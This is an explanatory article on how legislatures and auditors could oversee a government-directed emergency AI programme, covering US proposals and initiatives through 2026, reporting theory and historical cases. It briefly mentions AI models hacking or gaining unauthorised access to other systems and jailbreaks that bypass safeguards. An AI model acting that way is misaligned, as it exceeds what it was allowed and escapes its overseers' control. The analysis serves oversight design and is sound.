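# Oversight of a government-directed emergency AI development programme

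## The programme and its overseers

A government-directed emergency AI programme is a state's attempt to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, under its own direction. To save time, the government relaxes some of its usual rules on budgeting, competition or disclosure. Overseers find out what the executive is doing and get faults corrected, but they do not run the work. In most democracies, the overseers are legislative committees and the audit office that examines public spending for them. The United States also has inspectors general, who work inside the agencies they oversee.

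As of December 2026 the United States has no full programme of this kind. It has a formal proposal for one, a large federal effort to apply AI to science, a voluntary pledge by AI companies, and a White House task force whose powers the government has not published.

### Degrees of state direction

How closely a government directs AI development matters to overseers because their legal rights mostly apply to public money and public records. In the loosest arrangement, a government only coordinates private companies. It convenes them, asks for pledges and collects warnings about incidents, while the companies build the systems and pay for them. An audit office then has little to examine, because little public money is spent and the important records belong to the companies.

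A government that wants more control can become the main customer. It signs large contracts for models, computing power and data centres, and it may order suppliers to fill those contracts before any others. The companies still employ the engineers and own most of the equipment, but the state sets the goal and the pace. US law generally lets the audit office trace this spending through a contractor's records if the agency negotiated the contract instead of awarding it by sealed bid.

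In the most centralised arrangement, the state runs a single project with its own sites, staff and security rules, and the companies work inside it. Overseers have their strongest legal claim to information here, because most of the records are government records. They also face the most secrecy, so fewer people may be allowed to read those records.

The distinction between a government buying work from firms and running the work itself can blur. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission whose proposal is described below, told Axios (2025) that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project were "all contracts with industry". Firms did much of that work, but the government owned the bomb plants and set the terms. A programme could therefore begin as a set of contracts and become a state project without a law declaring it one.

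### The Commission's proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes the most direct official call for an emergency programme. Congress created the 12-member Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The report's first recommendation, published in November 2024, is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as systems that match or beat human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

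The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI supply chain.

Federal agencies usually have to ask Congress for operating money each year. Multiyear contracting authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases in one contract. Suppliers like the certainty, and there is a reasonable case for such contracts for data centres, which take years to build. But the congressional committees that control the money lose much of their yearly chance to question the spending and refuse it.

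The DX rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and deliver it ahead of unrated business. The system has two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programmes of the highest national priority. A DX rating could put an AI programme first in line for chips, networking equipment and electrical transformers. Other customers, including defence programmes with a DO rating, would then wait longer. These delays don't appear in any appropriation, so an auditor who examines only spending would miss them.

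The recommendation doesn't specify an amount of funding, a deadline or an agency to run the work. Kuiken told Axios that the programme would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the rest to the executive. Neither of the recommendation's two listed actions requires reporting to Congress. This omission is odd, because elsewhere on the same list the Commission wanted the Commerce Department to send the relevant committees full information on certain export licences within 30 days of granting them.

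All 12 members voted to approve the report, which gives the idea some political weight. The vote is weaker evidence of the idea's merits, because it covered 32 recommendations at once and the Commission's field is China, not AI safety. Kuiken argued that the United States must get to AGI first and should assume that China might surprise it at any time. When Axios asked about loss of control, he answered that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer addresses who should hold the technology but leaves open whether anyone could control it. That places a heavy responsibility on whoever oversees the work while it is under way.

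### What exists in December 2026

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a national AI programme. The Department of Energy leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is its director. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of US research and development within a decade by linking the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems.

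The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), published in February, set out what the mission would work on first. The 26 challenges range from combining research and production in manufacturing to digitising eight decades of nuclear research. Some have numerical targets that an auditor could later check. For instance, the department wants AI to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10 percent. Others, such as advancing "next-generation microelectronics", have no such targets in the announcement. Progress towards the headline goal of doubling scientific productivity is even harder to check, because there is no agreed measure of it. Auditors need a baseline, meaning the cost, schedule and performance promised at the start, and only parts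 of one are public for Genesis.

The work has grown quickly. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), and by the mission's first anniversary Gil was speaking of 33 challenges (*2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*, 2026).

The programme's total funding is harder to establish. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry partners another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The industry share consists of computing power, access to models and similar contributions, presumably valued by the companies themselves. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate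 draft would cap Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices at roughly $467.8 million. In late November the department was still running on a stopgap at the previous year's funding levels, due to expire on 11 December. These figures cannot be added up into a budget, because they mix pledges, gifts in kind and a one-year ceiling. But a committee that looked only at the Energy Department's Genesis money would probably miss a large part of the effort.

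In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He may well be right. But he oversees both Genesis and the department's Office of Science, which has $8.4 billion in funding, so he is responsible for both the budget that would lose the money and the programme that would gain it. Auditors exist to settle this kind of dispute, and an outside examination of the accounts would carry more weight than his denial or the reports.

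Genesis falls well short of what the Commission proposed. It aims to speed up science rather than build AGI, the companies keep their models and provide access to them, and the mission depends on ordinary appropriations that Congress can refuse. Gil's remark to FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress" reflects that dependence. It resembles an emergency programme in its ambition, which has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project, and in its national security work. The department's under secretary for nuclear security has tied Genesis to modernising the nuclear deterrent, so some of it is probably classified already.

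The other federal steps concern the companies that build frontier systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase in an official title does not indicate how capable the systems are. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to keep an internal team that checks that the controls work, and to accept outside audits and oversight by their boards. The internal controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and are also meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unauthorised access to other systems.

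The accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", is not legally binding and creates no public programme, budget or contract. A company that commissions an audit under the accord must report the result to its own board. Congress could ask for a copy, but the accord gives it no right to one.

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Most of what the public knows about its remit comes from press accounts of a charter the White House had not released. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs from that charter: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission,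 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. Its report to the president is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cyber and infrastructure risks, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system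 for AI laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards).

The leaders of the Force have told companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated, but it is unclear how they would enforce this. The charter reportedly lists a legal duty to notify as a matter to examine, which suggests that the Force does not believe it can impose one now. Its members do have powers through their own agencies that a company would be unwise to ignore, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to investigate companies and the Pentagon's contracts. None of this amounts to directing AI development, but an emergency programme would benefit from inheriting a working reporting channel from the laboratories.

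The Force is a poor source of information for a legislature. Several influential Republican senators did not hear of the plan before the announcement, according to Politico reporting cited in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the effort lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection is more than partisan, because a statute would normally set out what such a body may do and what it must report, and the Force has no statute.

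The newest federal step is narrower. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which enforces the law and does not develop AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

Abroad, state direction mostly takes the form of industrial policy. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it steers companies through plans, funds and public purchasing. In February 2025, the European Commission launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites. Neither plan appears to be an emergency programme, but it is hard for outsiders to tell in China's case, because its normal rules require so little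 disclosure that relaxing them would leave few traces.

### What each overseer may demand

Congress divides the work among several kinds of committee. Authorising committees write the laws that create programmes and set their limits, appropriations committees provide the money, and oversight committees investigate across the whole government. The armed services and intelligence committees also claim jurisdiction over anything military or secret. A programme that drew on the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would answer in part to all of these committees, which is one reason some people have proposed a new committee for AI.

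Congressional committees can hold hearings, request documents and subpoena papers and testimony. If the executive resists, enforcement through the courts is slow, so withholding money is usually the stronger threat. In practice the majority party controls these powers because its chairs decide what to investigate, so the elections of November 2026 matter a good deal. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports early counts that gave Democrats at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats. Novak expects investigations once the new Congress sits in January. In Britain, House of Commons select committees have a comparable power to send for "persons, papers and records".

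The US audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), works for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, which gives some protection from political pressure. The GAO has a statutory right to agencies' records of their activities and spending, and it can sue an agency that refuses, though it has very rarely done so. It cannot order changes, so its influence comes from publishing findings and recommendations that committees then take up. The UK's National Audit Office has similar rights of access to the documents of the bodies it audits, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of a policy. It could examine whether an AI programme delivered value for money, but not whether Britain should be racing to develop AI.

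Inspectors general are much closer to the work. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from contractors. They report to Congress twice a year. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem to the head of the agency, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days. Their independence is limited, however. A president can remove an inspector general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The secretary of defense may also halt an inspector general's audit on certain national security grounds, but Congress must be told.

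Each of these watchdogs is also limited to its own agency. The Energy Department's inspector general can examine that department's part of Genesis but has no general right to see the accounts of the other agencies that have pledged money. The problem is worse for the Super Intelligence Force because it answers to the White House, which has no inspector general.

### What an emergency takes away

The people who run any large programme know more about it than its overseers do. The engineers see a failed test on the day it happens, their managers see a report, and a committee sees a summary if somebody decides to send one. Formal powers to demand information are only a partial remedy, because a committee has to know roughly what to ask for and cannot obtain records that nobody made.

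In normal times, routine procedures keep overseers better informed without a subpoena. An agency that wants money must explain in writing, months ahead, what it will buy and why. Congress could reject the $1.2 billion request because the White House had to make it publicly and attach it to an office.

Open tenders are another source. The agency publishes what it needs, rival firms submit prices, and a losing bidder who suspects unfairness can protest to the GAO. Competitors know the market far better than auditors do and have a strong incentive to complain. Anyone can also compare later results with a published plan, even one as patchy as the Genesis challenges.

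In an emergency, governments drop these routines, usually for defensible reasons. A yearly budget cycle is slow next to AI development. An open tender takes months and reveals to rivals abroad what the government is buying, and a detailed public plan would reveal more. Under the Commission's proposal, this could happen even if no one meant to escape scrutiny. Long contracts reduce the annual request for money, a DX rating moves scarce equipment without a budget line, and a race against China gives officials a reason to keep the rest secret.

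In an AI programme that works through contracts, the agency knows more than Congress, and the companies know more than the agency that pays them. Kupor acknowledged the gap between companies and government when he said that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He wants outside auditors, with officials able to check companies' claims and pursue enforcement. Congress has the same reason to want independent checks on the officials, because news of a laboratory failure has to pass through both the company and the agency before it reaches a legislator, and both may prefer to keep it quiet.

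## Complete reporting and effective reporting

An overseer who receives every report can still miss the few that matter. Legislators who suspect that officials are hiding failures usually demand more reports, which may help but may not be enough. It is therefore worth measuring separately whether a programme's reporting is complete and whether it is effective.

Completeness is the share of reportable events that reach the overseer. A reportable event is one that the rules oblige the programme to tell its overseers about, such as a breach or a failed safeguard. Effectiveness is the share of serious events on which the overseer acts in time to matter. It is the product of three chances:

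*Effectiveness = chance that the programme reports a serious event × chance that the overseer examines the report × chance that the overseer then acts in time*

If a programme reports 90 percent of its serious events, and its overseers examine 90 percent of those reports and act in time on half of what they examine, effectiveness is about 40 percent. Because the chances multiply, near-perfect reporting can't make up for reports that nobody opens. Demanding more reports makes a serious event more likely to be reported. But if the overseers' staff stays the same size, each report is less likely to be examined, and beyond some point effectiveness falls.

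The chance of timely action is the hardest of the three to measure. Feinstein concluded in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. This is only indirect evidence on timeliness, because an agency may change its behaviour long after the original failure caused harm.

### A worked example

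The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI programme logs 2,000 events a quarter, from crashed training runs to attempted intrusions, and 20 of them are serious. Its overseers have enough staff to examine 100 reports a quarter.

If the programme sends everything unsorted, the overseers examine one report in 20 and see one serious event on average. If it uses a filter that passes 80 percent of serious events and 5 percent of the others, it sends 115 reports, of which 16 are serious, and the overseers examine about 14 of those. If the programme lets the filter pass only 40 percent of serious events without telling the overseers, they receive 107 reports and examine about 7 serious ones.

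| Invented example, per quarter | Everything sent | Honest filter | Bad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 2,000 | 115 | 107 |
| Serious events among them | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Share of reports examined | 5% | 87% | 93% |
| Serious events examined (average) | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Serious events left unreported | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Serious events found in 100 random draws from the unreported log (average) | none to draw | 0.2 | 0.6 |

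If the overseers act in time on half of the serious events they examine, effectiveness is 2.5 percent when the programme sends everything and about 35 percent when it uses the honest filter. But if the rules make all 2,000 events reportable, the honest filter cuts completeness from 100 percent to less than 6 percent.

The bad filter is hard to detect from the reports alone. The pile is almost the same size, and although the smaller number of serious events might make overseers suspicious, an honest programme that had a safer quarter, with 10 serious events instead of 20, would also send 8 of them in a pile of about 107. Overseers who see only the alerts can't tell a programme that hides its failures from one that has fewer of them, and the managers would probably present the drop as an improvement.

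Overseers can draw entries at random from the part of the log that the programme didn't report, but a small sample doesn't reliably distinguish the bad filter from the honest one. With 100 draws, they have about a 48 percent chance of finding at least one serious event under the bad filter and about a 20 percent chance under the honest one. They would therefore miss the bad filter about half the time and wrongly suspect an honest programme about a fifth of the time. A sample of 1,000 would separate the two better, since it would contain about 6 serious events under the bad filter and 2 under the honest one, but these overseers would need ten quarters to examine it.

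Overseers would do better to search where serious events are likely. Suppose a search for abruptly halted runs and emergency repairs narrowed the unreported entries to 200, and these contained three-quarters of the serious events the filter had missed. Checking 100 of these entries at random would find, on average, 4.5 serious events under the bad filter and 1.5 under the honest one.

Overseers could also plant 20 realistic serious events in the log as a test. The honest filter should pass on about 16 of them and the bad one about 8. With a pass mark of 12, the honest filter would fail the test about 1 percent of the time and the bad one would pass it about 6 percent of the time. This works well for testing software or careless staff, but poorly for managers who hold back real events by hand, because planted events embarrass nobody and managers have no reason to suppress them.

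To catch deliberate suppression, the overseers need a list of failures from someone the managers don't control, such as the company that runs the data centre. If the list contains ten serious events, about eight should appear among the alerts. If only four do, the managers should have to explain why the others are missing.

### Why heavier penalties can make reports less informative

A programme may flood its overseers with information without meaning to hide anything, because its staff fear punishment for leaving something out. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem in banking. US banks must file a "suspicious activity report" when a customer's transaction looks like money laundering. The government fines banks that fail to report transactions it later finds to be laundering, but doesn't fine them for reporting innocent ones.

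In the model, a bank handles a single transfer. It can pay to monitor the transfer and receive a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than wrong but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at a small additional cost. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based on whether the bank filed a report. If it finds laundering in a transfer that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

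Some illustrative numbers make the result easier to follow. Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. Half of the transfers with a high signal are then laundering, compared with about 1.2 percent of those with a low signal. A bank that reports only high signals gives investigators a very good lead. But the bank will report a low-signal transfer as well if

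*chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of filing a report*

If the fine is large enough, the bank reports every transfer, even those that look innocent. Each reported transfer then has a one in ten chance of being laundering, which investigators knew before they received any reports. Takáts calls this "crying wolf".

The fine therefore has to fall within a range. If it is too low, the bank doesn't monitor, and if it is too high, the bank reports everything. As fines rise in the model, the expected number of prosecutions rises and then falls back to its level without fines. Society is then worse off than it would be without fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that give the government no useful information.

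No fine works if filing is very cheap compared with monitoring, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. With the numbers above, this happens once monitoring costs more than 7.2 times as much as filing. An AI programme could easily be in this position, since software can forward a log entry for almost nothing, while properly investigating a model's odd behaviour takes skilled people days.

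Takáts also found that the right fine gets smaller as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more serious harm more vigorously, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough. This matters for an emergency programme because legislators frightened of a technology will be inclined to set the harshest penalties they can.

His evidence from the United States fits the model but doesn't prove it. The Treasury's financial crime office raised its fines for failing to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, and the financial crime office complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct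 was suspicious. These are national totals over a few years, and the attacks of September 2001 changed much else about law enforcement during that time. Investigators may also use a report in ways that never lead to a laundering charge.

Evidence from Italy gives a reason to doubt that pressure to report always produces low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes in one group with changes in another, to study the effect of inspections on banks' reporting. Inspections led to more reports, notably when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report and object to bad reasons for reporting or for not reporting,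 whereas a fine for a missed case only pushes the bank to miss fewer.

A larger objection to applying the model to an AI programme is that banks report on their customers, and Takáts treats them as honest informants, whereas a government programme would be reporting on itself. Officials who disclose that their own safeguard failed may lose funding or their jobs, so they already have a reason to report too little. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report, meant to discourage banks from filing so many that they bury other reports. Both could make underreporting worse. He also suggested a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record, which looks more promising for a programme that needs its staff to admit mistakes.

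The model also assumes that a report does little more than signal concern, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. An AI programme can attach a severity grade and test results to each report, and its machine logs may survive for years. Overseers could use these to sort the reports and check them later. Takáts's warning therefore applies most strongly to a rule that punishes staff for each wrong judgement about what was serious, and much less to one that punishes them for destroying or falsifying a log.

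### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers don't have to rely on what a programme sends them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to find out what agencies are doing. The first, "police patrols", is centralised, active and direct, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Congress reads documents, commissions studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings. With the second, "fire alarms", Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and complain when something goes wrong. A losing bidder's protest to the GAO is one example.

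Scholars had often accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that a sensible legislator would prefer alarms. Patrols are costly, and much of the effort goes to agencies that are behaving well, while an alarm directs attention to a problem that somebody cares about. Alarms also improve the chance of examination, because people who know the subject have already sorted the complaints.

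Oversight that relies on outsiders to report problems works only if some of them can see what the agency is doing. An emergency programme tends to remove such observers. Without open tenders, there are no losing bidders to complain, and secrecy keeps researchers and journalists away from the work. Staff may still report problems if the law protects them.

Even when outsiders can see a problem, those who complain aren't a representative sample. A rival AI company has money, lawyers and a motive to report its competitor's failures, whether or not they are real. The people a future accident would harm aren't organised and probably don't know they are at risk. Complaints also come only after something has gone wrong. Congress can tolerate that delay when an agency mismanages a grant, because it can recover the money or change the rules. The delay is much worse when a failure could spread before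 anyone outside the programme notices.

Patrols have their own weaknesses. A patrol may have to read many entries to find one rare event, as the worked example shows, and officials can tidy up before a visit they expect. Several committees also share responsibility for most large programmes. Each may want more oversight but prefer that another committee use its staff time on it, so the patrols may never happen.

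Congress may not rely mainly on alarms. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concluded from new data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had considered. Frequent oversight isn't necessarily effective, but her finding weakens the claim that legislators are unwilling to conduct patrols. They will need to be willing to patrol a secret programme, because few people will be in a position to raise an alarm.

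### Reports that Congress orders but may not receive or use

Congress's easiest kind of patrol is to pass a law ordering an agency to report, and it does this often. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) identified more than 3,000 reporting requirements in laws enacted by the 2017–2018 Congress alone. The service, which does research for legislators, found them by keyword search and warned that it had probably missed some.

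There are so many reports partly because requiring them is a convenient compromise. The Congressional Research Service explains that when legislators disagree about giving the executive a new power, they can grant it on condition that the executive reports on its use. An emergency programme would involve many such bargains, which are useful to the legislators who had doubts only if the reports arrive and somebody reads them.

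Reporting to Congress has long been poorly managed. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) counted 2,680 requirements in force in fiscal year 1980. They produced about 4,000 reports a year, at a cost that agencies estimated at more than $80 million. A single committee could be due reports under as many as 386 requirements. Congress kept no adequate record of which reports it had received, and nobody followed up late reports or monitored what happened to reports after they arrived. GAO found that Congress had no means of knowing how many reports went unread, and did not try to measure the number itself.

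Nearly 40 years later, the Congressional Research Service still found no complete inventory of the reports agencies were required to submit or had submitted. Some deadlines were so vague that it was hard to tell whether a report was late. Agencies regard many of the requirements as a burden. GAO's *Federal Reports* counted 788 proposals from agencies to modify reports they had to produce.

Congress then tried to collect mandated reports in one place. Under the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, agencies still send each report to Congress but also deposit a copy with the Government Publishing Office (GPO), as GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* explains. Deposits began in October 2023. Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compared the public collection with the House clerk's official list of required reports. The coalition, which campaigns for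 public access to congressional information, extracted 3,297 requirements from the list and found 1,057 reports in the collection, but could match those reports to only 266 of the requirements, or about 8 percent.

An agency may have sent a report to Congress without depositing it, and the law exempts some reports from deposit, so the 92 percent figure does not mean that agencies ignore that share of their obligations. The coalition also used a language model to make many of the matches, and it describes the results as imperfect. Still, it found that most requirements had nothing in the collection under both strict and generous readings of the rules.

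The official list was also incomplete. It had no match for 395 of the deposited reports and omitted four agencies entirely, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Some gaps came from the coalition's own software, which at first failed to read six pages printed at a different angle from the rest. It therefore missed 47 requirements, including every one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a careless analyst could have published that omission as a finding about nuclear regulators.

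A new programme should fix its list of required reports before the first ones arrive. Each report should have its own number, a named official responsible for submitting it and a named committee that must acknowledge it. Congress can also make funding conditional on delivery. In its 2017 appropriations, it required the State Department to submit a spending plan before committing certain funds for Central America. Such conditions give an agency a strong reason to report on time, but they don't give anyone in Congress a reason to read the report.

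### What went wrong in the Recovery Act reports

Even when nearly everyone reports on time, their reports may be unreliable. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 was a $787 billion emergency response to the recession. It required recipients of its grants, contracts and loans to report every quarter on the money and the jobs it had created or saved. They had ten days after the end of the quarter to file, and the government published the results about 20 days later.

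In the first round, recipients filed 130,362 reports and claimed 640,329 jobs. GAO's *Recovery Act* (2009) examined the 56,986 reports from prime recipients, the organisations that received money directly from the federal government. It found 3,978 reports that listed jobs but no money received or spent. These accounted for 58,386 jobs, about 9 percent of all jobs claimed. Another 9,247 reports listed no jobs but a combined $965 million in spending.

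The White House thought this exaggerated the problem. G. Edward DeSeve, the president's adviser on the Recovery Act, argued that some of these mismatches were legitimate, according to Government Executive's *Auditor and lawmakers are skeptical of stimulus data* (2009). A company might hire people before the money came, or receive it too late in the quarter to hire anyone. He estimated that about 5 percent of reports contained errors. The two positions are compatible, since the auditors had identified reports that needed a closer look and didn't claim that every one was wrong.

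Many of the errors were in job counts. Recipients had to convert hours worked into full-time jobs, but the White House budget office's guidance didn't specify what period to use. One Californian university system used two months and another used a year, so their results differed by a factor of almost three. Four transit bodies in Pennsylvania each divided by a different number of hours. The sum of such figures looks exact but means very little. A count of "safety incidents" in an AI programme would have the same problem if one laboratory logged each failed test and another logged each week in which tests had failed.

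The checks on the data were also less thorough than the records implied. Federal agencies marked more than three-quarters of the prime recipients' reports as reviewed, but the rules let an agency do this without looking at each report. Recipients marked less than 1 percent as reviewed, though they may have checked their reports before filing them. A committee that saw only the review rate would have trusted the figures far too much.

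Highway projects did better, mainly because the Federal Highway Administration had most of its reporting system in place before the rush. It already had experience of estimating jobs, and another part of the law had made it collect project data twice before the first deadline. It required monthly payroll figures from contractors, filled in award numbers and amounts automatically, and could withhold payment from contractors who didn't comply. It then ran automated checks on all of its more than 7,000 reports and compared the job figures with its own estimates. An emergency AI programme that postponed its reporting rules until the work was running smoothly would be more like the schools and housing authorities, which had less experience and more problems.

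Government Executive's *Agencies find errors in Recovery Act spending reports* (2010) reported that more than 12 percent of the next quarter's reports still needed corrections, but that the corrections lowered the total by only about 4,000 jobs out of roughly 600,000. A high error rate can therefore leave a total nearly intact if the errors are small or cancel out. In safety reports, however, the total hardly matters, and a single misclassified event might be the one that overseers needed to see.

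Publishing everything also failed to make the figures clear. The reports covered only jobs funded directly by the Recovery Act's grants, contracts and loans, which made up $47 billion of the $173 billion paid out by then. Yet according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Recent GAO Report on Recovery Act’s Jobs Impact Widely Misunderstood*, some readers took the auditors to mean that the whole act had produced fewer than 640,000 jobs, or hardly any. Politicians would be at least as likely to misread a raw list of AI incidents, and a programme that logged its failures carefully could look more dangerous than one that didn't.

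### A complete record with selected alerts

A natural solution is for the programme to record every event but send its overseers only selected alerts. Overseers could open the full record whenever they wanted. With the honest filter, they should still examine 14 serious events, and the record should be complete enough to reveal a dishonest filter.

The record can be used to find patterns as well as to check the filter. A filter usually assesses events one at a time, and a single near miss (a safety failure that could have caused harm but didn't) may not seem to warrant an alert. Ten near misses with the same cause do warrant one, but someone has to be able to search the whole record to find them.

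Splitting the system could also avoid the problem of crying wolf. Takáts distinguishes suspicious activity reports, which depend on a bank's judgement, from the reports that banks must file on every cash transaction above $10,000. Investigators can check later whether a bank filed a cash report, so penalising a failure to file needn't distort anyone's judgement. By the same reasoning, the law could severely punish missing or altered entries in an AI programme's record but be lenient about honest mistakes in choosing alerts. Fixed rules invite evasion. Money launderers split large deposits into several just below $10,000, and managers could split one serious incident into several minor ones. Entries from the same run or the same fault should therefore share a reference.

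Even if everyone is honest, the arrangement reduces the number of serious events the overseers can examine. Suppose the overseers in the example set aside 20 of their 100 examinations to check the unreported part of the record. With 80 left for alerts, they would examine about 11 serious events a quarter instead of 14. If they drew the 20 from the shortlist of 200 suspicious entries, they would expect to find between three and four missed events a year under the bad filter and about one under the honest filter. Examining three fewer serious events a quarter is a real sacrifice, and a committee under pressure will be tempted to skip the checks. A separate team with its own budget would be safer, and would probably cost little compared with the programme.

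A record can also be incomplete from the start, and sampling it won't reveal events that nobody entered. The budget office estimated that more than 90 percent of Recovery Act recipients had reported, but this did not show what the others had done with their money. Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing the record with information kept for another purpose, as the highway officials did with payrolls. In an AI programme, they could compare logged training runs with the computing time that the government paid for. A large block of computing time without a matching run would need an explanation. This check would catch a hidden run more easily than a hidden failure within a properly logged run, so the programme would still need automatic logging, which doesn't leave staff to decide whether to make an entry.

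A complete list of a frontier system's weaknesses would help a foreign spy, so officials may reasonably object to compiling one. But engineers need most of the same information to fix the faults, so it will exist somewhere whether or not overseers can read it. The programme could reduce the danger by keeping the record in several separate systems and logging everyone who opens it, though this would make searches for patterns slower.

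There is also a political risk that, after an accident, a programme's managers will claim Congress already knew about the fault because it was in the record. A law setting up such a system should state that an entry in the record doesn't count as telling the overseers, and that a serious event still requires an alert.

On balance, keeping a complete record but sending overseers only filtered alerts is clearly better than sending them everything. It is also better than alerts alone, as long as somebody regularly checks what the filter leaves out. Without those checks, the complete record mainly gives a false sense of security. The checks require overseers who can open the record without the programme's permission, and in a secret programme very few people may have the clearance to do so.

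## Who may see a secret programme

Officials who run a secret programme often claim that they informed Congress. They may mean that they told a few leaders, that a committee could question the people in charge, or that auditors could read the records. Leaders at a briefing learn only what the officials choose to tell them. A committee can press the officials on what they left out, if its members know enough to ask and the officials agree to answer. Auditors who can read the cost reports and test results depend much less on anyone's answers, but they can review only what was recorded.

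### The Manhattan Project

The US Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb cost nearly $2 billion. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, believed that people should know only what they needed for their own jobs. He applied this rule to members of Congress too, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, and nobody gained access simply by holding an office.

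While the project was small, Groves had little need to tell Congress anything, because the Army paid for the work with money Congress had already granted under broader headings. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told his chief, Henry Stimson, in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the funds came from the Army Corps of Engineers' appropriation and from an account called "Expediting Production".

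By June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war production had begun asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building its plutonium works. At Groves's request, Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. History.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009) quotes Truman telling Stimson by telephone on 17 June that if Stimson thought the plant was all right, "that's all I need to know".

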